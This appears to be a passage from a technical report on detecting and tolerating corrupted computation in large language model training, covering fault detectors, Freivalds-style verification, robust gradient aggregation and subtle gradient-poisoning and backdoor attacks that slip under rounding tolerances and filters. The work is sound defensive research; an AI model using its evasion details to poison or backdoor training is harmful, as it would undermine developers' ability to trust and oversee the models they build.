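Those counts include only what somebody noticed. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a detector that monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of them had caused a visible failure. The example cluster runs 35 million GPU-hours in about 15 days, so at the same rate it would have more than one incident a day. The rate should fall as operators remove the faulty chips, as it did at ByteDance, which had 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

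A second ByteDance study, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 23 defective GPUs and found that standard stress tests miss more than 60 percent of such chips. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, and about 40 percent appeared after roughly a year of use. The vendor's analysis suggested that the cause was electrical wear from heavy computation. A chip that a foundry had designed to age early, like the one Heidary and Joardar simulated, would look much the same.

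The faults also depended on the data. One GPU returned wrong products only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. Some faults recurred on every replay of the same work, and others about once in 100 million replays. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts looked normal. An accidental fault can therefore behave much like a trojan triggered by particular data, and an operator who finds a fault can't easily tell whether it is an accident or a trojan.

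### Why detectors for random faults can miss chosen ones

Researchers usually test detectors by injecting faults into a healthy training run. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix-multiply instructions on a single GPU while training models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. Flips in a number's exponent could raise the loss (the measure of prediction error) or halt training, but flips in the sign or fraction had no noticeable effect on the loss.

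Their detector checks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and the gradient, and repeats the training step when it finds one. It added about 1 percent to the running time. Injected faults raised the largest model's loss after 10,000 steps from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26. But they turned fault injection off during each repeat.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, trained Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B on six A100 GPUs and flipped four random bits in each of 10 or 100,000 values at a time. In earlier tests on two smaller models, they found that errors in the queries and keys did the most lasting damage while barely changing the loss at first. A transformer compares queries with keys to determine which words are relevant to which. TrainSDC therefore computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results. For the rest of the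 forward calculation, it looks for a GPU whose activations grow differently from those on the other GPUs. It also rescales the gradients so that a bit flip is more likely to shrink a number than enlarge it.

When faults corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training diverged, while the protected runs finished with a loss within 0.001 of the fault-free loss. The protection's overhead was 1.65 percent of running time on Llama and 6.76 percent on Qwen. Smaller faults were harder to detect. When 10 values were wrong, the activation monitor, at its chosen setting, detected 35 percent of the test faults on Llama and 15 percent on Qwen.

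Random bit flips do visible harm mainly by producing enormous numbers, but a trojan can make smaller changes. Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 1 or 10 percent. At first, the loss differed from that of an unmodified run by less than 5 percent, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Nobody has shown how much an attacker could achieve with changes this small, but somebody watching the loss curve would probably miss them.

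These detectors also rely on the suspect hardware. TrainSDC does a calculation twice, which catches temporary faults because they are unlikely to recur in the same way, but a trojan triggered by its input would act both times. AEGIS has the same weakness because it replays suspicious calculations on the training GPUs when they are idle. Comparing each GPU with the others also fails if they all have the trojan, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

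Such detectors are still worth running. AEGIS reduced performance by only 0.86 percent in production, and it would detect a crude attack as well as accidental errors. Detecting a careful attack requires checks on other hardware.

### Repeating the work on other chips

The simplest check is to run every computation twice and compare the results. If the owner of the example cluster paired up its 48 replicas and gave both replicas in each pair the same data, the cluster would have the useful output of 24. Half the chips would also have to come from another source, since identical chips can share a trojan. Few developers would accept this for a whole training run.

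Spot checks take much less compute because they repeat only a random fraction of the work. Each unit they repeat is one replica's work on one training step.

1. The cluster keeps the weights at the start of the step, the batch of data and the gradient that the replica contributed.
2. A machine the owner trusts draws a random number to decide whether to check this unit. It does so only after the replica has handed over its gradient.
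3. If the unit is chosen, independent accelerators repeat the calculation, and the trusted machine compares the two gradients.

If the owner checks a fraction $q$ of the units and the attacker corrupts $k$ of them, the chance of checking at least one corrupted unit is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

| Fraction checked | 1 corrupted | 30 corrupted | 300 corrupted | 3,000 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
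| 1% | 1% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 96% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Recomputing 1 percent of the work in the example cluster takes about 983 extra accelerators of the same speed. This is a cheap way to protect against a trojan that has to act often, but it gives almost no protection against one that acts only once. Whether a single bad gradient can do lasting harm depends partly on how the cluster averages it with the other 47 gradients, and robust averaging can limit the damage.

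If the owner checks 1 percent of the units, a trojan that corrupts one unit after another will corrupt 100 on average before a check catches one. The result also arrives after the run has moved on. The owner therefore has to keep backups from before the corruption started and be willing to discard the work done since.

Recording a replica's contribution is hard because only the running total travels around a ring, so the replica's own gradient never appears separately. If the software requests a copy from the accelerator, a trojan could supply the correct gradient for the record and add a different one to the total. The recorder therefore has to capture both what enters the accelerator and what leaves it, and take the difference. For a trillion two-byte weights, one replica's gradient is 2 terabytes, so keeping all 48 would take 96 terabytes per step. To limit storage, it makes sense to draw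 the random number as soon as the step ends and delete whatever the check doesn't need.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes far less work than computing it. In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published a method that adds a row of column totals to the first matrix and a column of row totals to the second. After the multiplication, the extra row and column of the product should match the column and row totals of its other entries.

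Some errors leave the totals unchanged. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give this example:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -6 \\ 1 & 6 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 6 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rows of the product add up to 11 and 13, and both columns add up to 12. If a fault swaps the two columns, every total stays the same and the check passes.

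Freivalds' test replaces the plain totals with randomly weighted ones. To check a claim that $C = AB$, the checker picks a random vector $r$, computes $Br$, multiplies that by $A$, and compares the result with $Cr$. With $r = (1, 3)$, the example goes as follows.

- $Br = (-17, 19)$, so $A(Br) = (23, 25)$.
- For the correct product, $Cr = (5 + 18,\; 7 + 18) = (23, 25)$, which matches.
- For the swapped product, $Cr = (6 + 15,\; 6 + 21) = (21, 27)$, which doesn't.

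If every entry of $r$ is 0 or 1 at random, a wrong product passes at most half the time. This is because, once all of $r$ is fixed except the number that multiplies a wrong entry in $C$, at most one of the two choices for that number can make the error cancel. Each new random vector at least halves the attacker's chance, so after 20 rounds it is below one in a million. With whole-number arithmetic and a wider choice of random numbers, one round can be enough. *Maverick* (2026), a design for checking the output of language models, puts the chance of missing an error at no more than one divided by the number of values in the number system.

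The test takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication because it only multiplies matrices by vectors. Multiplying two matrices of width $n$ takes about $2n^3$ operations, and the test takes about $6n^2$. The ratio is $3/n$, or roughly 0.02 percent for matrices 16,384 wide. The test saves nothing if the original job was a matrix times a vector, as *Maverick* also points out, but training processes text in large batches and mostly multiplies big matrices.

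The test takes longer in practice than its operation count implies. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) ran ten rounds of it on the GPU that had done the multiplication, using 32-bit numbers. On an H100, the ten rounds took 1.06 percent as long as the multiplication at a width of 16,384, compared with 0.18 percent for the arithmetic alone. The difference arises because matrix-vector work spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory. The test took 0.48 percent as long as the multiplication at a width of 32,768, but 185 percent as long at 1,024, so repeating the multiplication is faster for small matrices.

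A separate checker also has to receive the matrices. Two square matrices of width 16,384 and their product take up 1.6 gigabytes in 16-bit form. An accelerator that does a quadrillion operations per second, about the peak speed of an H100, finishes the multiplication in 9 milliseconds, but a network card that sends 50 gigabytes per second takes 32 milliseconds to transfer the matrices. Even with no other traffic, the card could send the checker only about a quarter of the multiplications. Checking 1 percent would use less than 4 percent of the card's bandwidth.

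*Slalom* (2018) ran the test in a protected area of a CPU to check an untrusted processor. Because the weights of a finished model don't change, the checker could prepare part of the calculation in advance. In training, the weights stay fixed for only one step, but the checker can still receive them once per step and afterwards only the other two matrices, which cuts the traffic by up to a third.

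A passed test shows only that $C$ matches the $A$ and $B$ that the checker received. If the trojan altered $A$ earlier, the multiplication is correct but the answer is still wrong. The checker therefore has to follow the data from one operation to the next, including operations that aren't multiplications. Those involve less arithmetic, but Zheng and colleagues found some accidental faults that appeared only in them.

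### What the accelerator must not know

Spot checks and Freivalds' test work against a deliberate attacker only if the checker doesn't have the same trojan and the accelerator can't predict what the checker will examine.

Running the test on the same accelerator, as *Kernel Contracts* does, violates both conditions. The chip can report that its answer was right even when it was wrong, and it holds the random vector in its own memory. A chip from another maker is the obvious choice of checker, and a slow one may be enough if it tests only a sample of the results. The checker has to handle unencrypted weights and activations, so it belongs behind the same guarded exit as the rest of the cluster.

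It is just as important that $r$ be unpredictable. AEGIS uses plain totals, which is equivalent to setting every entry of $r$ to one. A trojan that adds 5 to one number in a row and subtracts 5 from another leaves the row's total unchanged. If any other $r$ were available to the trojan in advance, it could cancel the error in the same way with a little more arithmetic. A fixed vector is fine for accidental errors, which are what AEGIS was built for.

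The order of the steps also matters. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a checker that saves an unchangeable copy of the GPU's claimed answer before drawing its secret random vectors, then uses only that copy. This prevents the GPU from choosing errors that would pass the test or swapping the answer afterwards. *Slalom* shows that a checker can reuse a vector many times as long as it stays secret, although the chance of missing an error may grow in proportion to the number of uses.

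The owner should record a suspect accelerator's original results and check them elsewhere, rather than have the accelerator repeat its own work. A replay can look different from normal training, for instance because it runs a small piece of a calculation in isolation, and a trojan that detects the difference could stay dormant. Checking recorded results elsewhere avoids this problem because it doesn't change what the accelerator runs.

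### How much error can hide behind rounding

Two healthy chips often give slightly different results for the same calculation. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Then $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 101. Accelerators split long sums among thousands of circuits, and different models of chip add the parts in different orders. A checker therefore has to accept small differences, so an attacker can alter results without being detected if the changes are small enough.

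*TAO* (2025), a system for checking neural networks run by strangers, measured typical differences of $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ between devices, which didn't build up from layer to layer. *TAO* also considers an attacker who changes the model's final answer by adding small errors at chosen points, each within the accepted limit. Limits based on measured differences leave less room for this than limits based on worst-case rounding, but they depend on the chips measured. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) sets its limit from the results of honest GPUs, but an owner who suspects every GPU of one type can't be sure of having an honest one.

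Ji and colleagues calculated how a version of Freivalds' test behaves with rounding. Their random vector contains normally distributed numbers instead of zeros and ones. If the checker ignores differences up to $\epsilon$, a wrong product passes one round with probability

$$p \le 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For errors confined to one row, $\sigma$ is their combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the formula gives the exact probability.

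| Size of the error | Chance of passing one round | Chance of passing ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the tolerance | 8% | 1 in 100 billion |
| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | 2% |
| A tenth of the tolerance | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

More rounds make the test much better at catching errors near the tolerance or above it, and do nothing about errors far below it.

In training, the tolerance can be large enough to hide tampering. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounds each number by up to 0.4 percent. If a row of $C$ has 16,384 entries of similar size, their rounding errors together shift the matching entry of $Cr$ by about a fifth of a typical entry of $C$. An attacker could change one entry in the row by that much, or every entry by about as much as rounding does, without the change standing out from rounding error.

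AEGIS, by Lei and colleagues, detects accidental faults using totals taken before the results are rounded. This is possible because matrix circuits such as Nvidia's add up products in 32-bit form and round only the final result. When the totals were taken from the rounded results instead, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected as reliably. An outside checker can't read the 32-bit values unless the accelerator exports them, and exporting the whole product in that form raises the traffic from 1.6 to 2.1 gigabytes per multiplication. Alternatively, the checker could use the coarser test on rounded results for most of the work and recompute a few randomly chosen entries exactly.

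### Making two chips agree to the last bit

If two healthy chips always gave identical results, the checker wouldn't need a tolerance and could compare short hashes instead of terabytes of numbers. To make the results identical, software has to perform every addition in a fixed order. This adds little overhead on identical chips and a great deal on different ones.

| What has to match | Where somebody measured it | Cost |
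|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs on the same type of GPU | ByteDance's production training | less than 0.01% of step time |
| Repeated runs on the same type of GPU | A 7-billion-weight Llama on eight H100s | 1.6 to 8.2% |
| The backward pass of one attention program | An H800 | up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| Runs on different types of GPU | A 1-billion-weight Llama on an A100 | 67% longer training |

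The ByteDance figure comes from Zheng and colleagues, who wrote their own versions of several operations and also fixed the network's order of addition. The range for the 7-billion-weight model comes from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. The attention figure, which *Kernel Contracts* cites, covers only one operation and so overstates the effect on a whole training step.

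The last row comes from RepOps, a software library designed to produce identical results on different hardware. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. For each number in a matrix product, RepOps adds the terms one after another in a fixed order, and it computes different numbers in parallel. On an older T4 GPU, training the same Llama model with RepOps took almost five times as long as normal. RepOps handles only 32-bit numbers, while frontier runs mostly use 16 or 8 bits. It works on one GPU at a time, and the published benchmarks cover only Nvidia chips.

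The owner faces the same choice as when checking a model's text for hidden data. Identical chips can produce exactly the same results but could share a trojan, while chips from different makers require either a tolerance for small differences or much slower arithmetic. The owner would have to use the slower arithmetic for the entire training run, even if checking only 1 percent of it, because the original results have to match the checker's. For a large run today, a tolerance is more realistic.

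### Finding the first step where two runs disagree

If two groups of accelerators run the same stretch of training and get different weights, running it a third time could show which group is wrong, but that would take a lot of computation. Arun and colleagues instead use refereed delegation, in which a small trusted computer settles the dispute by redoing only a tiny part of the work.

1. Each group saves its state at regular intervals and sends the referee a hash of each saved state.
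2. The referee finds the first interval where the hashes differ. Both groups repeat that interval and save their states more often. This continues until the disagreement comes down to a single training step.
3. Both groups repeat that step and send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in it.
4. The referee finds the first operation that differs. If the two groups used the same inputs and got different outputs, it computes that one operation itself and rejects the group that got it wrong. If they differ about the inputs or about which operation to perform, it checks the earlier hashes and the model's description.

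In a run of 10,000 steps with 100 saved states, the first comparison narrows the search to 100 steps and the second to one. The groups repeat only about 1 percent of the run. Using 20 saved states per round would cut storage to a fifth but raise the repeated share to a little over 5 percent. A trillion weights with two optimizer averages each, all in 32-bit form, take up 12 terabytes, so 100 saved states need 1.2 petabytes.

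The referee reaches the right answer if at least one group is honest. If both groups have the same trojan and return the same wrong weights, there is no dispute for the referee to examine. *Verde* therefore can't replace a second source of chips, but it lets a modest CPU decide which source's result is correct.

Full refereed delegation doubles the computing, and RepOps slows both runs. If RepOps adds 67 percent, the total is about 3.3 times the computing of ordinary training. A cluster owner could instead use the method for spot checks, and call in the referee only when a repeated step disagrees with the original. The original and repeated steps would still need identical arithmetic. The search for the first difference becomes unreliable if it uses a tolerance instead of exact hashes, because harmless rounding differences appear from the first operation.

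### Mathematical proofs of training

A cryptographic proof of computation would remove the need for a second accelerator. The untrusted machine produces a short proof along with its result, and a small trusted computer checks the proof without repeating the work. Even if the machine has a trojan, it is practically impossible for it to produce a convincing proof of a false result. Most research concerns zero-knowledge proofs, which also hide the data and weights from the checker. Owners checking their own clusters don't need that secrecy, though an outside inspector may.

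The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Arun and colleagues put it at at least 10,000 times the original computation, and cite a system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate of about 500,000 times for training, at which a 22-day run would take 30,000 years. In the largest example they list, proving one step for a model with 13 billion weights took about 250 seconds on an A100. That step was only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The systems they survey also prove a fixed-point version of the calculation, which isn't exactly what the GPU computed.

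They propose to reduce the cost by proving only samples of the calculation. During training, the cluster would publish hashes of six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step, and separate devices would record the traffic between servers. An auditor would later choose a step at random. The cluster would repeat that step and prove that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation match the published hashes. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, mostly to make the arithmetic repeatable. The estimate excludes the work of producing the proofs.

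Nobody has built this system, and its designers expect a working prototype to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or the NVLink traffic inside a server. Like any spot check, its sampling would probably miss an attacker who needs to corrupt only one step.

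## Training on when some accelerators return corrupted gradients

An owner who can't catch every bad gradient in time can still limit the damage by combining the replicas' gradients in a way that gives no single replica much influence on the result. Researchers developed most of these rules between 2017 and 2021 and tested them mainly on small image classifiers. Nearly all the rules assume that fewer than half of the replicas are bad.

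### How one bad worker controls a plain average

A Byzantine worker is a participant in a distributed computation that may return anything, including values chosen to do harm. In a training cluster, each worker is a replica. The standard setting assumes that up to $f$ of the $n$ workers are bad and that the defender does not know which. The attacker knows the defence, can read the other workers' gradients and can coordinate the bad workers. A trojan would rarely have so much information, but a rule that withstands this attacker also withstands a weaker one.

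Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single bad worker can make a plain average come out as any vector it likes. If it wants the average to be $U$ and the others send $V_1, \ldots, V_{n-1}$, it sends

$$V_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i$$

Suppose five replicas train a model with only two weights. Four good replicas send the gradients (1, 4), (2, 6), (3, 5) and (4, 5), which average (2.5, 5). To reverse the training step, a trojan in the fifth replica sends $5 \times (-2.5, -5) - (10, 20) = (-22.5, -45)$. The average of all five is now (−2.5, −5), so the model moves in exactly the opposite direction. A trojan that can't read the other gradients couldn't reverse the step this precisely, but it could still ruin it by sending enormous numbers.

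### Four rules that limit a worker's influence

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle one of the $n$ proposed values. The trimmed mean drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values, with $b$ at least $f$, and averages the set $U_k$ that remains:

$$\hat{g}_k = \operatorname{med}(g_{1,k}, \ldots, g_{n,k}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat{g}_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i \in U_k} g_{i,k}$$

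Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one worker's whole gradient. It gives each worker a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and uses the gradient with the lowest score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \text{nearest } n-f-2} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

Krum's score must count only a worker's nearest neighbours. If it counted every worker, one bad worker could send a vector distant enough to shift the centre of the group, and a second could get the best score by proposing that shifted centre. Krum's proof requires $n \ge 2f+3$, but later variants, such as the one in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), require only $n > 2f$. Krum also discards most of the good gradients, and one replica's gradient is about seven times as noisy as the average of 48. A version called Multi-Krum therefore averages several of the best-scoring gradients.

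Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centred clipping. It starts from a guess $v$, normally the combined gradient from the previous step, and limits how far each worker can pull away from it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector that worker $i$ sends and $\tau$ is the clipping radius. One worker can move the result by at most $\tau/n$, no matter how large a vector it sends.

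The table applies these rules to the five gradients above, with $f = 1$. For centred clipping, the previous result is (2, 4) and the radius is 3.

| Rule | Combined gradient | Distance from the good average (2.5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−2.5, −5) | 11.2 |
| Median | (2, 5) | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | (2, 4.67) | 0.6 |
| Krum | (3, 5) | 0.5 |
| Centred clipping, one round | (2.13, 4.26) | 0.8 |

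Krum chooses (3, 5) because its two nearest neighbours give it a score of 3. The bad gradient scores about 6,100.

None of the rules recovers the good average exactly, and some error is unavoidable. Yin and colleagues showed that if each of $n$ workers has $s$ training examples, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\frac{f}{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

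The first term comes from the bad replicas and the second from ordinary sampling noise. With one bad replica out of 48, the first is 0.02 and the second is 0.14. The two are equal at about seven bad replicas. The formula leaves out constant factors and applies to simpler problems than neural networks, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a good rule can make one bad replica fairly harmless.

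### Recovering the exact gradient by repetition

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the error altogether by having several workers compute every gradient. In the simplest version, workers form groups of $2f+1$, all workers in a group process the same data, and a trusted server takes the majority answer. At most $f$ workers in a group can be bad, so at least $f+1$ return the correct gradient. Training then produces exactly the model it would have produced without an attack.

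Chen and colleagues proved that no scheme with less repetition can guarantee this. With only $2f$ copies, $f$ bad workers could all return the same false answer and tie the vote.

Protecting the example cluster against one bad replica would take groups of three, so its 48 replicas would produce the useful output of 16. Protecting it against two would take groups of five. DRACO ran much faster than the methods it was compared with, but those methods used the geometric median, which is slow to compute, and the models were image networks. The vote also needs results that match to the last bit, which in practice means identical chips. If those chips share a trojan, two replicas in a group can return the same wrong gradient and outvote the third.

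### Small shifts that pass the filters

The early rules assume that a harmful gradient lies far from the others. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that it needn't. Their bad workers use their own correct results to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each value. Then they all report $\mu + z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough that some good workers happen to lie even further out. To become the median, the bad workers need $s$ good workers beyond them, which gives

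$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - f, \qquad \Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 24 bad workers out of 50, $s$ is 2 and $z$ can be as large as 1.75. In the example cluster, 12 bad replicas out of 48 could shift each value by about 0.6 standard deviations, five could shift it by 0.2, and a single one would have no room at all.

The shift is tiny in any one step but always in the same direction. With 20 percent of workers bad and a shift of one standard deviation, the accuracy of a small image classifier fell by 66 percent under Krum, 45 percent under the trimmed mean, and 52 percent under Bulyan, a rule that combines the two. These must be relative losses, because the model reached only 59.6 percent accuracy without the shift. The plain average did best, losing 28 percent, because it diluted the shift among all the workers. Krum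 did worst because it often selected a bad worker's vector and used nothing else.

Baruch and colleagues also planted a backdoor, with 24 percent of workers bad and a limit of 0.2 standard deviations. The classifier trained with Krum gave the attacker's chosen label to 95 percent of images with a bright square in one corner, compared with 7 percent for the one trained with the plain average. A stronger version of the attack succeeded against the plain average on an easier task, so averaging is not a defence either.

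Such an attack can have a larger effect on a larger model, because a small shift in each of $d$ weights adds up to a total shift $\sqrt{d}$ times as long. For a trillion weights, $\sqrt{d}$ is a million. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of the median and trimmed mean is $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable error.

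Karimireddy and colleagues replied with a proof and a remedy. They proved that any rule which ignores the past leaves an error that never goes away, however long training continues. The remedy is for each worker to send its momentum, a running average of its own gradients:

$$m_{t,i} = (1-\beta)\,g_{t,i} + \beta\,m_{t-1,i}$$

Momentum averages a worker's gradients over many steps, which cancels most of the random noise but preserves a constant push. With momentum $\beta = 0.99$, independent noise shrinks to about 7 percent of its original size, so the push stands out from the noise. In tests on an image network with 25 workers, five of them running Baruch's attack, centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without an attack. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) extends the idea to other aggregation rules.

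Momentum works only if the same workers stay bad throughout training. If different workers can be bad at each step, the proof of lasting error applies to every method. A chip trojan triggered by a pattern in the training data would behave much like the second case, because it would act in whichever replica received the pattern.

The other result is that rules that look for the middle of the group can fail with no attacker present. In one test, each digit in a set of handwritten digits was half as common as the one before. Models trained with the median or Krum learned only the two most common digits, because gradients from the others always looked like outliers. Language data also has many rare words and topics. If a word occurs in the batches of only ten replicas, the other 38 may have zero gradients for the numbers that represent it, and the median is then zero. Large batches reduce this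 problem but probably don't remove it.

### One bad chip spoils a whole replica

The accelerators in a replica work on the same gradient and pass each other intermediate results. One bad accelerator can therefore spoil the work of all 2,048. If a fraction $p$ of accelerators is bad and they are scattered at random, the chance that a given replica contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^{2048}$$

This reaches one half at $p \approx 0.00034$. At that rate, about 33 bad accelerators out of 98,304 would spoil 24 of the 48 replicas on average. The next table compares each rule's limit with the number of scattered bad chips needed to reach it.

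| Rule | Most bad replicas its design allows, out of 48 | Bad chips that spoil that many on average |
|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping (limit of the proof) | 4 | 4 |
| Bulyan | 11 | 12 |
| Krum | 22 | 29 |
| Median or trimmed mean | 23 | 31 |

Centred clipping often works with more bad workers than its proven limit of 10 percent. Karimireddy and colleagues tested it with 11 bad workers out of 25 against a different attack. But no rule can work once more than half the replicas are bad, and they proved that the error can then be unlimited. If a foundry put the same trojan in every accelerator of one make, and the cluster uses only that make, all 48 replicas are bad. Using different vendors' chips in different replicas could restore a good majority.

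A cluster divided into smaller replicas tolerates more bad chips. With 256 accelerators per replica, the cluster would have 384 replicas, and about 266 scattered bad chips would spoil half of them. Model size limits how small the replicas can be. At 16 bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model would take up 62.5 gigabytes on each of a replica's 256 accelerators, before any activations.

Robust averaging therefore suits clusters where only a few chips are faulty or tampered with, such as those from one bad batch. It would also contain some of the accidental errors that already occur in large clusters. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would help. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults on a single GPU and left the spread of errors between replicas to future work.

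### Fitting the rules into a sharded cluster

In most of this research, a trusted server collects every worker's complete gradient. Large clusters instead use all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every worker with the sum of the gradients. In a ring all-reduce, workers pass along only running totals. A robust aggregation rule has to compare the individual gradients before they are summed, so it doesn't work with a ring all-reduce or with in-network reduction, where the switch returns only the total.

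The simplest change would be for each accelerator to collect the slices held by its 47 counterparts in the other replicas. Each accelerator would receive 46 gigabytes per step, which would take almost a second at 50 gigabytes per second. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) uses a pattern that transfers less data, called butterfly all-reduce.

1. Each accelerator cuts its 1-gigabyte slice of the gradient into 48 pieces of about 20 megabytes.
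2. It keeps one piece and sends each of the others to a different counterpart.
3. It now has all 48 versions of one piece, and combines them with centred clipping.
4. It sends the result to the other 47.

Each accelerator sends 1.9 gigabytes, the same as in a ring. Each accelerator needs up to a gigabyte of memory to hold the 48 versions, or less if it processes them in portions.

An accelerator that combines one piece of the gradients can corrupt that whole piece, which covers about 10 million weights, by returning false results, and clipping does not prevent this. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore add a test similar to Freivalds'. If $x$ is the correct result of centred clipping, the clipped differences $(g_i - x)\min(1, \tau/\lVert g_i - x \rVert)$ add up to zero. After the accelerators have published hashes of their data, they jointly draw a random direction $z$. Each then computes the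 dot product of its clipped difference with $z$, and these products must add up to zero. Randomly chosen accelerators also recompute some of the gradients, and the protocol bans any accelerator caught cheating. The amount of extra communication hardly grows with the size of the model. An owner who trusts the CPUs could have them combine the pieces instead, but transfers through the CPU are currently much slower.

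Sharding also means that no accelerator has a complete gradient, but Krum and clipping need distances between complete gradients. Each accelerator could compute the distances for its own slice, and the accelerators could then add them up. Krum compares every pair of replicas, and 48 replicas make 1,128 pairs. For a trillion weights, these comparisons take about 35 billion operations per accelerator, which is well under a second of work. A bad accelerator could still report false distances.

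Alternatively, the cluster could apply the rule to each slice separately, which would tolerate far more bad chips if a trojan corrupted only the slice on its own chip. With 33 bad chips scattered over 2,048 positions, the chance that no position has more than one bad value among its 48 is better than three in four. But a trojan could instead send false activations to its neighbours, which would corrupt slices throughout the replica.

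Worker momentum requires every replica to keep its own running average, which adds another number for each weight. If that number is stored in 4 bytes, the memory per weight rises from 16 bytes to 20. Developers who save memory by dividing a single copy of the optimizer state among all replicas could not do the same with the momentum.

### Results on language models

By September 2025, there had been almost no work on training large language models with Byzantine workers. *Go With The Flow* (2025), a paper on decentralized training, described such work as non-existent that month, but Gorbunov and colleagues had already pretrained ALBERT-large, a small language model, with almost half of the workers Byzantine. Larger tests have followed, mostly from people who want to train models on strangers' computers over the internet.

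*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) deals with bad workers inside a replica that uses pipeline parallelism, in which each worker holds a few layers of the model and passes its activations to the next. Trusted verifiers between the stages keep running averages of the activations and of the gradients that come back. They flag a worker whose values are too far from the average, and ban it after repeated violations.

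Most tests trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on 128 workers, a quarter of them bad. The verifiers caught nearly all attacks on activations, typically within about seven training steps. They missed every worker that flipped the signs of some of its gradients, and the final loss rose from 3.82 to as much as 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too subtle to detect do limited harm, and their other results mostly support this. In the largest test, with 4 billion weights and 176 workers, the verifiers caught 69 percent of the bad workers, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67.

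Finding the bad stage lets the cluster tolerate more bad chips than rejecting a whole replica does. If each replica in the example cluster had 16 stages of 128 accelerators, it would take about 530 scattered bad chips, instead of 33, to spoil half of the copies of each stage. But the method needs verifiers fast enough to handle all the traffic between stages, and about 1,000 attack-free steps at the start. It also needs a majority of good copies at every stage, so it too fails if every chip has the trojan. Replacing the plain average with Krum or Bulyan did no significant harm to training, but those tests did not include attacks on the averaging itself.

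Low-communication training would make robust rules easier to apply. In DiLoCo, a method from Google, each replica trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change in its weights. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, pretrained a model with 107 billion weights this way over a 1-gigabit-per-second network. If the example cluster's replicas shared their changes every 30 steps, a trusted server could collect all 48 complete updates for an average of 3.2 terabytes per step, instead of 96. However, the replicas would drift further apart between exchanges, which might make an attacker's changes harder to detect.

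A training system can survive crashes and still be vulnerable to false values. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central synchronizer merges updates from whichever groups of chips are ready. It weights each group by the square of its token count, divided by its step count, and takes both figures from the group's own report. A group that claimed ten times its true token count would get 100 times its proper weight. Among eight otherwise equal groups, it would control 93 percent of the merged update unless something checked the figures.

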